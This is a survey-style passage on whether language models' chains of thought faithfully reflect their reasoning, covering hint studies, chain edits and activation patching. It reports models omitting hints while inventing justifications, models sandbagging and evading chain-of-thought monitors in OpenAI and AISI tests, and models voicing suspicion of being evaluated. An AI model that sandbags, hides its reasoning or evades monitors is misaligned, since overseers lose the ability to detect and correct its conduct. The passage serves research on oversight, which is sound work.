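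Sometimes a chain of thought is useful to neither the model nor a reader. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long attempt at one problem that made no progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that its reasoning didn't support it. Bachmann and colleagues associate this kind of lucky guess with a potential that stays near zero until the very end. They found that pattern in 20% of the correct chains of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% of those of Qwen2.5-7B and none of those of Qwen3-32B.

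### Looking for a hint in the chain

To test whether a reader can recover the cause of an answer from the chain, researchers need to know the cause, so they usually plant one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I keep coming back to C." If the model switches to C, they presume the hint caused the switch and check whether the chain acknowledges it.

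The best-known figures come from a study Anthropic published in April 2025. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up a justification for the wrong answer and left out the hint. A reader of one of those chains could easily tell which answer the model would give, but would be misled about why.

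Disclosure rates are hard to compare across models because each rate covers only the questions where a hint changed the model's answer, and those questions differ from model to model. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found that the average share of questions on which a hint changed the answer ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Hints in the categories "unethical" and "sycophancy" had the most effect, and a pattern in the order of the answer options had the least.

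The rate also depends on which text the reader sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searched for words related to the hint in cases where a model had followed it. Such words appeared in the thinking in 88% of these cases, in the visible answer in only 33%, and in neither in 12%. A developer who can read the thinking is therefore much more likely to see signs of the hint than a user who sees only the answer.

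The gap between that 88% and Anthropic's 25% and 39% depends partly on what counts as acknowledging a hint, as well as on the different models the studies used. A keyword search counts a chain that mentions the hint and rejects it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a stricter scheme, in which a judge model classifies the chain as never mentioning the hint, mentioning it without relying on it (for example, "the user suggests C, but that is wrong"), or using it as a reason, such as to break a tie. A chain that mentions a hint, dismisses it and then gives the hinted answer may mislead a reader more than one that never mentions it.

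Models also change their answers by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) accounts for this by asking each question many times with and without the hint. If p₁ is the share of hinted attempts that give the hinted answer and p₀ is the share of unhinted ones, the effect of the hint is p₁ − p₀. Suppose a model chooses C in 40% of attempts with the hint and 10% without it. The hint then accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points, or three quarters of the C answers. The other quarter would probably have been C anyway, and in those cases a chain that doesn't mention the hint omits nothing that changed the answer.

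Even when the hint did cause the answer, the chain may show the hint's effect without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* gives examples in which a model given a hint stretches the meaning of a word or skips options it should have considered. In one, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear. A careful reader could spot the weak step, though perhaps not the reason for it. In some models, more than half of the chains judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more compute to answer also made them much more likely to mention the hint.

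These unfaithful chains differ in ways that matter to a reader. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might lead to obviously illogical reasoning, or might add a slight bias that builds up over many reasonable-looking sentences. Close reading would expose the first kind but probably not the second.

A model's later explanation of its output can be less reliable than its chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers reliably changed models' outputs by inserting reasoning into their chains. Although the inserted reasoning was there in the chain to read, the models rarely mentioned it when asked afterwards, particularly when it was extreme. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible insertions relatively often, but extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

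### Whether an informative chain is enough

METR's reader could detect that a model had used a clue even when the chain didn't acknowledge it. An overseer who wants to know only whether the model cheated may therefore not need a faithful chain. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI defend this position. They define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest in a model's behaviour from evidence such as the chain. The chain has to contain the relevant information and the monitor has to understand it.

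Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Strictly, its chain is unfaithful because it omits part of the calculation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the working. They conclude that full faithfulness is too strict a requirement for oversight and may be impossible to measure.

Others worry that people will trust chains for purposes that need more than this. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers that used chains of thought in their models or datasets also presented them as making the model interpretable. The estimates were 16 of 42 for medical papers and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems. A doctor who reads a chain to check whether a diagnosis rests on the right symptoms needs to know what the model relied on, whereas someone trying to catch misconduct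 may only need chains to look different when the model misbehaves.

The case for relying on informative chains is therefore strongest for detecting misbehaviour. If models that exploit a flaw in their task tend to write about it, a monitor can catch them whether or not the writing contributed to the exploit. But models may stop writing about their exploits if they don't need to do so to carry them out. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor chains may be fragile, and they recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

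Guan and colleagues measure monitorability by scoring monitors with g-mean2, the squared geometric mean. For a detector, this is usually the share of bad cases it flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores 0.

In the tests that add a hint or make some other change to the prompt, the score makes sense only if the change increases the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Guan and colleagues originally kept every case where the change appeared to increase it. But a change with no real effect will appear to have one about half the time by chance, and the monitor is then marked down for missing an effect that wasn't there. They now split the samples for each case, using 60% to check that the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score.

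This correction changed one of their findings. During a training run for a frontier model, monitorability had seemed to fall in a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). After the correction, too few cases from later in the run showed a real effect for the score to be reliable, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging.

### Monitorability of released models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their chains. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't control its chain will struggle to hide things from a monitor.

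Six months later, in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and could sometimes get past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The decline in monitorability holds across most output lengths, according to the system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, so shorter chains alone are unlikely to explain it.

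OpenAI notes that the findings on evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign of steganography, the hiding of secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But not all the evidence comes from tests with instructions to evade. According to the system card passages in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI also tested Astra under conditions where it did nothing to change the signals that reached the monitor, and its standard evaluations showed a decrease.

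GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon, if it has any now, in the cases where it matters most. He may be right, but he also notes that monitors with access to both the chain and the model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

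OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models reason without a chain and how well they can control the chain when they write one. Better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

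The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their chains when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

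The 40-minute figure measures what Astra can do without a chain. It doesn't show that Astra ignores its chain when it writes one. But the more Astra can do without a chain, the more tasks there are on which it could ignore its chain without losing accuracy. On those tasks, an overseer has less reason to expect the important steps to appear in writing.

Another test raises doubts about how well monitors use the chain. Exame reports that AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. With only a record of the model's actions, the monitor missed 19% of the runs that contained a violation. When it could also read the full chain, it missed 51%. The chain may have supplied innocent-sounding reasons for the violations, or models from the same family may miss the same problems. OpenAI's system card gives neither an explanation nor the number of runs, so the exact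 figures deserve little weight. In other published tests, reading the chain helped monitors catch problems that they missed from the actions alone.

Test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Exame also describes a November study in which OpenAI looked for chains that voiced a suspicion of being tested. Depending on the model, 57% to 83.7% of chains did so in one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding sessions. A monitor can use a suspicion that a model writes down, but it can't tell how many models have the same suspicion and leave it out.

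### Identical chains get identical scores

Models A and B from the earlier example both write "17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 = 80", but only A takes its answer from that text. A verifier would give both chains an SR of 1. A weaker model would get the same help from either chain, and a monitor would predict 80 from both. Even a better reader couldn't tell the models apart from these chains, because the two texts are the same.

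This limit also applies to the hint studies. They establish that the hint affects the answer by asking the question with and without it, before anyone reads the chain. As with Turpin and colleagues' biasing features, the hint may have worked through the chain or by a direct path, even if the chain says "I chose C because of the hint".

An outside reader's failure to understand the chain is just as hard to interpret, because a model may need a chain that no outside reader can understand, as with Liu and colleagues' codebook.

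## Editing the chain and watching the answer

If two models write the same chain of thought but only one uses it, an experimenter can find out which one by editing the chain and seeing what each model answers. Researchers have tried four main kinds of edit, which test different things.

| Edit | Question it tests |
|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | Does the model need the rest of the chain? |
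| Putting an error into a step | Does the model take up what the step contains? |
| Replacing the chain with filler | Does the content matter, or only having some text there? |
| Shuffling the chain | Does the order matter? |

### Cutting the chain short

Lanham and colleagues ran most of these tests in 2023 on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as a conversational assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and had the model write 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards. The researchers cut each chain off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer each time. They counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the complete chain.

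The results varied widely between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model's answers with and without the chain differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. To get one number per task, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of unchanged answers against the share of the chain provided and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero means the model gave the same answer wherever they cut the chain. AQuA scored 0.44, and the easiest science questions scored 0.02.

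These scores did not track how much the chains improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, chains raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest score, 0.26. Chains can change many answers without raising accuracy if they make about as many answers wrong as they correct.

Yu and colleagues' score for Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) applies the same test to probabilities, which can register changes too small to alter the answer. In a plain version, a chain *t* has *n* steps, *t*₁…ₖ is its first *k* steps, and *y* is the answer the model gives after the whole chain. The score is the average loss of probability over all the cuts:

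CIR = (1/*n*) × Σₖ [p(*y* | *q*, *t*) − p(*y* | *q*, *t*₁…ₖ)], for *k* = 0 to *n* − 1

One could also ignore the sign of each difference or compare logarithms, which would give different numbers.

Suppose a model gives the answer 80 a probability of 0.30 with no chain, 0.70 after the first line of "17 + 25 = 42, 42 + 38 = 80", and 0.98 after both lines. The final probability is 0.68 and 0.28 higher than the two earlier ones, and the score is the average of these differences, 0.48. If a second model's probabilities are 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, its score is only 0.02. The second model hardly needs the chain, but it may still use it, because its own calculation could be a backup.

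Scores of this kind also work badly when a model is nearly certain of a one-word answer. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried a similar step-by-step score on a model that had to choose between speaking and staying silent. They report that its decision had a probability near 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted. The score stayed at zero, so it couldn't separate genuine reasoning from reasoning they knew the model had written after the fact. This can't have been true of every decision, because their other edits reversed many of them. Still, a CIR near zero may reflect either an overconfident model or an unused chain.

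A model can also appear not to need its chain if the experimenter removes it but lets the model write another before answering. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed the whole chain on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition. DeepSeek-V3.1 got none of them right when it had to complete the words "Thus, the answer is" immediately. When it could write freely, it got 46.3% right, because it reasoned again in the space meant for the answer. With its original chain, it scored about 88% in both conditions.

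Forced answers also show how much the need for a chain depends on the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the same model scored 47.0% without a chain, compared with 25% for random guessing, and 78.8% with one.

Deleting a single step from the middle of a chain usually reveals little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the correct answer after losing an important step, and attributes this to repetition in the chain. One chain printed by Chen and colleagues contains its answer, 70, seven times, mostly in double-checking. A model that copied its answer from that chain would still give the same answer if any one of those lines were deleted.

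### Putting an error into one step

Lanham and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake, then had the original model write the rest. For a question about the share of a population that owns at least four televisions, the correct working multiplies 24% by 30% to get 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead. It clearly followed the error, but a test that checked only for an answer of 6% would have missed this.

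Jia and Mu ran a much larger version of this test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, and had the model continue from there. In GSM8K word problems, they changed a number or an operation. For MMLU exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they used misleading sentences that confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, or denied a fact. They placed the edits a quarter, half, or three quarters of the way through the chain.

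In one of their examples, the step "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" becomes "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12". The model might carry on as though nothing had happened and write that she has 8 apples, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It might point out that the problem says 3, which is self-correction. Or it might write that she now has 12, which is error propagation. A second language model sorted 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, into these groups:

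| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Accuracy before the edit | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answers don't depend on its chains when tasks are easy for it, but come to depend on them as tasks get harder. These figures alone can't establish this, because GSM8K was the only dataset with numerical edits. Gemma's answers might have stayed the same after those edits because the problems were easy or because changed numbers are easy to ignore.

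To separate the two explanations, they tried misleading sentences on GSM8K and numerical edits on a hard arithmetic task from BBH. This gave a matched comparison of error propagation:

| Type of edit | GSM8K (easy) | BBH multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of edit caused more wrong answers on the hard task, so the type of edit can't explain the whole difference between datasets. The size of the inserted error didn't matter much. Adding 1 to a number in the hard arithmetic led to a wrong answer about as often as doubling it and adding 3.

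The type of edit matters more than Jia and Mu's headline statistic suggests. Across 28,584 continuations, their regression attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. But changing a number caused errors about three and a half times as often as inserting a misleading sentence on hard arithmetic, and slightly less often on BBH's logic and counting tasks. This may be because an error spreads when the edit changes a part of the step that the model needs. The regression also measures difficulty by ranking four groups of tasks, which differ in subject and format as well.

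Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the role of difficulty, because every subject has the same four-option format and received the same kinds of edit. Gemma answered 93% of high-school psychology questions correctly and followed errors 7.5% of the time. In college mathematics, it answered 36% correctly and followed errors 52.2% of the time. Jia and Mu consider this comparison their cleanest evidence, and it avoids most of the problems with comparing whole datasets.

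The 40.9% for BBH is probably too high. Two people checked a sample of 500 continuations by hand, including 60 picked at random from the three datasets. Among the BBH items in those 60, they found error propagation in 24%, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The automatic scoring marked some correct answers wrong when they were words or option letters. The order of the datasets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

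"Error propagation" is also a broad category, because it includes any continuation that ends in a wrong answer. Some edits may only have confused the model. Jia and Mu describe numerical edits on the logic and counting tasks as off-topic noise, yet these edits still led to wrong answers in 18.9% and 16.2% of cases. However, words from the inserted text reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong, so the model was using at least some of the errors. Under the stricter definition of load-bearing, which requires the answer to change to match the edit, the true rates are likely lower than those in the tables.

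Errors propagated in 33.5% of cases when the edit came a quarter of the way through the chain, but in 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. An early error has more steps in which to spread and less correct working before it.

Making the model continue its chain, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, still leaves the question in its context, so the model can work the answer out again as it writes. Jia and Mu argue that this setup prevents such recalculation, but it may well have happened in many of the bypassed GSM8K problems, where the model would only have had to go back to the problem to find the 3.

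### The DeepSeek comparison

All three datasets were harder for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than for Gemma, and Llama followed errors more often, at rates of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, also answered fewer questions correctly than Gemma on every dataset, so by the difficulty argument it should have followed more errors too. But its rates were 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH, well below Gemma's on the two harder sets.

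Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking, a habit that comes from reinforcement learning and that the small model would have acquired from R1. But the placement of the edits may also explain it. Like R1, the small model writes its thinking first and then a worked solution, and Jia and Mu edited the solution. If the thinking remained in its context, the model could have taken the correct result from there. The low rates may therefore show that the model relied more on one part of its chain than on another.

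The sample was also smaller and less typical. Jia and Mu kept only solutions with at least four steps. This left 1,603 continuations and, they note, excluded many of the easier MMLU questions. They also had the model always choose its most probable next token, and it answered only 38.5% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with a published figure of about 85%. These results are weak evidence about how reasoning models behave in normal use.

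### When the model notices the error

The error propagation rate doesn't count self-corrections, although a self-correction also shows that the model read the altered step. On MMLU, DeepSeek's small model followed the error in 2.7% of cases, and the automatic judge found a self-correction in another 46.0%. The model therefore showed signs of having read the edit in 2.7% to 48.7% of cases, depending on how many of those corrections are real.

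The text often doesn't show whether a model corrected an error or ignored it. In one of Jia and Mu's logic problems, the altered step gives the value of "not(True)" as true. Gemma continues the calculation with the right value, false, without comment. It may have read the error and rejected it, or ignored it. The judge was instructed to count this as a correction, while the human labellers counted such cases as bypass.

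Jia and Mu tried four versions of those instructions on the 15,336 continuations that hadn't gone wrong. The share classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The human labellers reclassified 86 of the 119 supposed self-corrections in their sample as bypass.

A low rate of error propagation could therefore come from a model that ignores its chain or from one that reads it carefully.

### Edits with a known correct response

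In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written steps into an answer, so they could calculate the answer each edit should produce. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a list true or false and adding up the weights of the true items. If only the items worth 3 and 2 are true, the grade is 5, and changing the item worth 2 to false should lower it to 3. In the other tasks, the model checks a claim through yes-or-no questions, checks a statement against a table by writing a query, or predicts a short program's output by tracing its variables.

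Twelve models received their own steps back with an edit and were asked for the answer again. The largest, Qwen3-235B, responded very differently on two of the tasks. In the chemistry task, its grade matched its own marks 83% of the time and the edited marks equally often. In the programming task, its output matched its own trace 74% of the time but the edited trace only 17% of the time.

The difference probably comes from the direct path from prompt to answer. The program was still in the prompt, and a capable model can work out what a short program does by reading it. The models were poor at grading chemistry answers without the list, with an average accuracy of 27%. Changing a variable in the trace also makes it contradict the program, so a model that returns the program's true output may have noticed the error. Somov and colleagues count that as a failure to follow the trace.

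Their main measure also makes models look less consistent than they are. It takes the share of cases where the answer matched the steps before the edit and subtracts the share where it matched both before and after. The second share will almost always be lower because it requires two matches instead of one. The average gap was roughly 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks. Qwen3-235B has a gap of 13 points on the chemistry task even though it matched the edited marks as often as its own.

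Comparing the average agreement rates before and after the edit avoids this problem. By that measure, agreement fell by about 6 points in the chemistry task, 15 in claim-checking and 16 in programming, and rose by 19 in the table task. It rose there because the models' answers rarely matched their own table queries before the edit. Models follow edits less reliably on tasks they can solve another way, but the overall drop is smaller than the headline measure suggests.

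Somov and colleagues introduced an error when the model's steps were right and corrected the steps when they were wrong. In most cases, models followed the introduced errors more often than the corrections. This would be a problem for a doctor who corrects one item on a model's diagnostic checklist and expects the diagnosis to change. However, the two edits were tested on different questions. Only wrong steps can be corrected, and the questions where the model got them wrong may be harder in other ways, including the final calculation.

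Most of the inconsistency disappeared when the models could pass the steps to a program that applied the rule, while firmer instructions made little difference. Some of the original failures may therefore have been mistakes in arithmetic or logic by models that were trying to follow the edit. But the models may instead have been answering directly from the question, which the program prevents by calculating the answer only from the steps it receives.

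These structured steps are much shorter and more regular than an ordinary chain of thought, and Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning. Their results apply most directly to systems that have models fill in checklists or forms.

### Replacing the chain with filler

Lanham and colleagues replaced whole chains with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. If the chains had helped only by giving the network extra runs, the dots should have helped too. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight tasks, and it fell slightly on some. This is evidence against hidden calculation as the explanation, at least for a model that had never learned to use dots. Lanham and colleagues also reworded the chains, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't seem to depend on anything encoded in the exact phrasing.

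Later work has used filler as a control for other edits. Mendi and Bent studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain. Cutting its chains in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3%. The first result therefore doesn't establish that the missing half had determined more than a quarter of the decisions.

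Much of that sensitivity came from Qwen3-8B's default, which is to speak. Without a chain, it almost always spoke, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Nearly all the changed decisions went from silence to speech. Any change to the reasoning seems to push the model back towards this default, whatever the reasoning contained.

Mendi and Bent attribute the 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two figures to the content of the half-chain they kept. They call the effect modest but reliable, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, half of a real chain is probably more familiar input for the model than a block of filler, so the difference may still partly reflect a reaction to unfamiliar text. Fluent reasoning about another conversation, like the mismatched passages that Liu and colleagues used, would be a fairer control.

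The measure was also unstable. Mendi and Bent trained three more versions of the model with the same reward for correct decisions, changing only the random seed. The differences between the effects of filler and cutting were 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. The negative result means that filler disturbed that version's decisions less than cutting did.

These results all come from one task and one fairly small model, and few tasks have such a strong default answer. The control is still worth using elsewhere, because any score that relies only on cutting the chain, including CIR, may count the model's reaction to missing text as dependence on the text's content.

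### Shuffling the chain

Chen and colleagues took finished chains from three models, shuffled the lines, and made each model answer immediately from its own shuffled chain. Accuracy on the AIME problems hardly changed. GPT-OSS-120B went from 91.3% to 90.9%, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 88.7% to 89.7%, and OLMo-3.1-32B stayed at 78.0%. Even when all the words were in random order, the models scored between 62% and 90%. Accuracy collapsed only when they shuffled individual tokens, which breaks up words and numbers.

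The paper summarises the drop in score from shuffling lines as less than half a percentage point across all models and subjects, but its own results for programming problems contradict this. On those problems, OLMo's score fell from 55.9% to 46.3%, GPT-OSS's from 50.3% to 43.4% and DeepSeek's from 63.5% to 61.0%. These drops are hardly surprising, since the lines of a program have to be in the right order.

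Other edits to the same mathematics chains show that the models do use them. GPT-OSS scored 4% on the AIME problems when it had to answer without a chain, and zero when Chen and colleagues kept its chains but masked all the digits. Removing every letter and leaving the numbers and symbols lowered its score by only 1.3 points. The model clearly needed the numbers in its chain, though it could find what it needed in any order.

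Part of the reason is that a finished chain usually states its answer, so the model only has to find it. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. The chain that states 70 seven times also contains "21 + 49", so the model could easily recompute the answer even with every 70 masked. The model can find a stated answer or redo a sum like this when the lines are out of order.

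Order may matter much more while the model is still writing. In the same chain, the model first works out that two quantities must be 28 and 56, subtracts 7 from each to get 21 and 49, and then adds those. It couldn't have taken the last step without the earlier results. To test this, an experimenter would have to shuffle a partial chain, not a finished one, and let the model continue, as in the tests with inserted errors.

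Chen and colleagues also added the sentence "Thus answer: 123." to GPT-OSS's chains up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3%. They conclude that the relationships between the numbers keep the model on the right answer, which may be true. But the false answer was the same every time and had no connection to the working, so a model that read the chain closely could easily have dismissed it.

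### Keeping only the correct answers

Jia and Mu began with 11,390 questions and kept the 7,691 that Gemma answered correctly. This suits a test of whether an edit turns a right answer into a wrong one, but the score may not hold for the questions Gemma got wrong.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this kind of selection matters on arithmetic problems whose correct answers they could always compute. Let *C* be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if it gives the appropriate new answer after an edit. The selection then changes the score by:

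Δ = Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1)

The covariance Cov(*A*, *C*) is positive if the model tends to respond properly to edits on the same problems it answers correctly. Δ is zero if *A* and *C* are unrelated or if the model answers every problem correctly.

GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 problems correctly. It responded properly to the edit in 50.7% of all cases and in 58.1% of the cases where its original answer was right, so keeping only correct answers raised its score by 7.4 percentage points. These figures imply that it responded properly in about 43% of the cases where its original answer was wrong. Keeping only correct answers raised the scores of three other models by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points. Only the 6.0 and 7.4 point increases were statistically significant.

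The selection could also affect comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score of the four models over all the problems, at 55.5%, but came third among correct answers only, behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but rankings in other papers may be just as close.

Pan and Pan found that the number of operations in a problem accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest remains unexplained. Problems with fewer operations were easier to answer, both at first and after an edit. Pan and Pan also counted missing or unreadable responses as failures to respond to the edit, and leaving these out made all four gaps smaller.

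However, their edits change a value in the problem, not in the model's chain, and the model then solves the problem from scratch. A proper response therefore mostly means solving a second, similar problem, and we should expect success on the two to be related. For this reason, the 7.4 points shouldn't be used to correct results from experiments that edit the chain itself.

In those experiments the bias might even go the other way. Gemma followed inserted errors more often on harder questions, and keeping only correct answers removes many of the hardest. Jia and Mu's rates could therefore be too low, especially for BBH, where they discarded 42% of the questions compared with 14% for GSM8K. They can't check this with their scoring method, because it can't detect whether an edit affected an answer that was already wrong. Tasks like those of Somov and colleagues, where every edit implies a particular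 answer, would let researchers include questions the model got wrong.

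## Evidence from inside the network

When an experimenter edits a chain of thought, the model can detect that the edited line contradicts the question and work around it. Researchers who have the model's weights can change the network's internal state instead of the text.

At each token, every layer of the network outputs a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which is the input to the next layer. A mechanism called attention lets the network use the hidden states of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. If a model uses a step it wrote earlier, it does so through the hidden states at that step's tokens.

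### Patching one step of a lookup problem

In activation patching, the experimenter runs a model on two slightly different prompts and copies hidden states from one run into the other. The lookup task of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suits this well. Suppose a prompt includes these facts:

- The owner of Tavik is Brask.
- The friend of Brask is Grunkum.
- The boss of Grunkum is Velmo.
- The boss of Plivet is Dorrin.

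Asked for the boss of the friend of the owner of Tavik, the model writes "Step 1: Brask", "Step 2: Grunkum", "Step 3: Velmo" and answers Velmo. To test step 2, the experimenter does the following:

1. Change the second fact to "The friend of Brask is Plivet" and run the model, which now writes "Step 2: Plivet".
2. Save the hidden states at the tokens of "Plivet" at one layer, such as layer 8.
3. Go back to the original prompt and the original text up to "Step 2: Grunkum", and put the saved states in place of the ones at "Grunkum".
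4. Let the model continue.

The prompt and the chain both still contain "Grunkum". If the model then answers "Dorrin", it must have used the hidden states at step 2. If it answers "Velmo", it probably got the name from somewhere else.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made 250 such problems with two to six links and kept the 224 that Qwen3-4B solved in the required format. Patching a step at layer 8 switched the model's answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of 851 cases. Putting the same states at a random position did so in 11.3%, and patching after the model had answered never did. As a benchmark, they patched the fact in the prompt and had the model write the whole chain again, which switched the answer in 83% of cases. They say the stated steps carry about 96% of that effect, although 76.9 is closer to 93% of 83.

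The effect of changing the step disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because the information that later tokens use from it had already reached them at lower layers.

### Text edits and patches disagree

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also changed the names in the text of the same chains, which switched the answer in 88.2% of cases. Among the steps where they could compare the two tests, 111 passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test. The gap between the tests was 20.2 percentage points on problems with two links and 6.6 points on problems with six. They conclude that text edits overstate how much models use their chains, especially on easy problems, and that researchers should treat scores from text edits as upper bounds.

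Another possibility is that patches understate it. A patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers unchanged, so later tokens can still get "Grunkum" from them, whereas a text edit changes every layer. When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also replaces only part of the name. Text edits exceeded the 83% benchmark, which suggests that patches change less of the network. But that doesn't obviously explain why the gap was three times as large on the easiest problems, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane may be partly right.

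### An audit layer by layer

In February 2026, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used patching to measure damage instead of a switch to a predicted answer. They ran a model with and without a chain, then replaced the hidden states at the chain's tokens with states from the run without one. *D*(chain) is the resulting drop in the log-probability of a reference answer. *D*(control) is the drop from patching the same number of random tokens outside the chain. For each layer, their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) is:

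CMI = max(0, *D*(chain) − *D*(control)) / (*D*(chain) + *D*(control))

If patching the chain causes a drop of 0.6 and patching random tokens causes a drop of 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. When both drops are tiny, the index is set to zero because the ratio would mostly reflect noise.

On 20 yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, the average index across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, an ordinary model nearly four times its size. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning explains the difference. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.0555 and Qwen3-4B scored zero, the reverse of their order on the lookup task.

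These numbers are weak evidence about chains of thought because the models didn't write the chains. For StrategyQA, the researchers put background facts and a breakdown of the question into the prompt. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the "chain" was just the sentence "Let's think step by step", so the near-universal scores of zero are unsurprising. The researchers also tested DialoGPT-large, a conversational model, on 20 GSM8K word problems and describe the five that scored zero as pure bypass. But by their own figures, the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1% on all 20 problems when it had only the question, so it can hardly have been bypassing the chain to reach answers it already knew.

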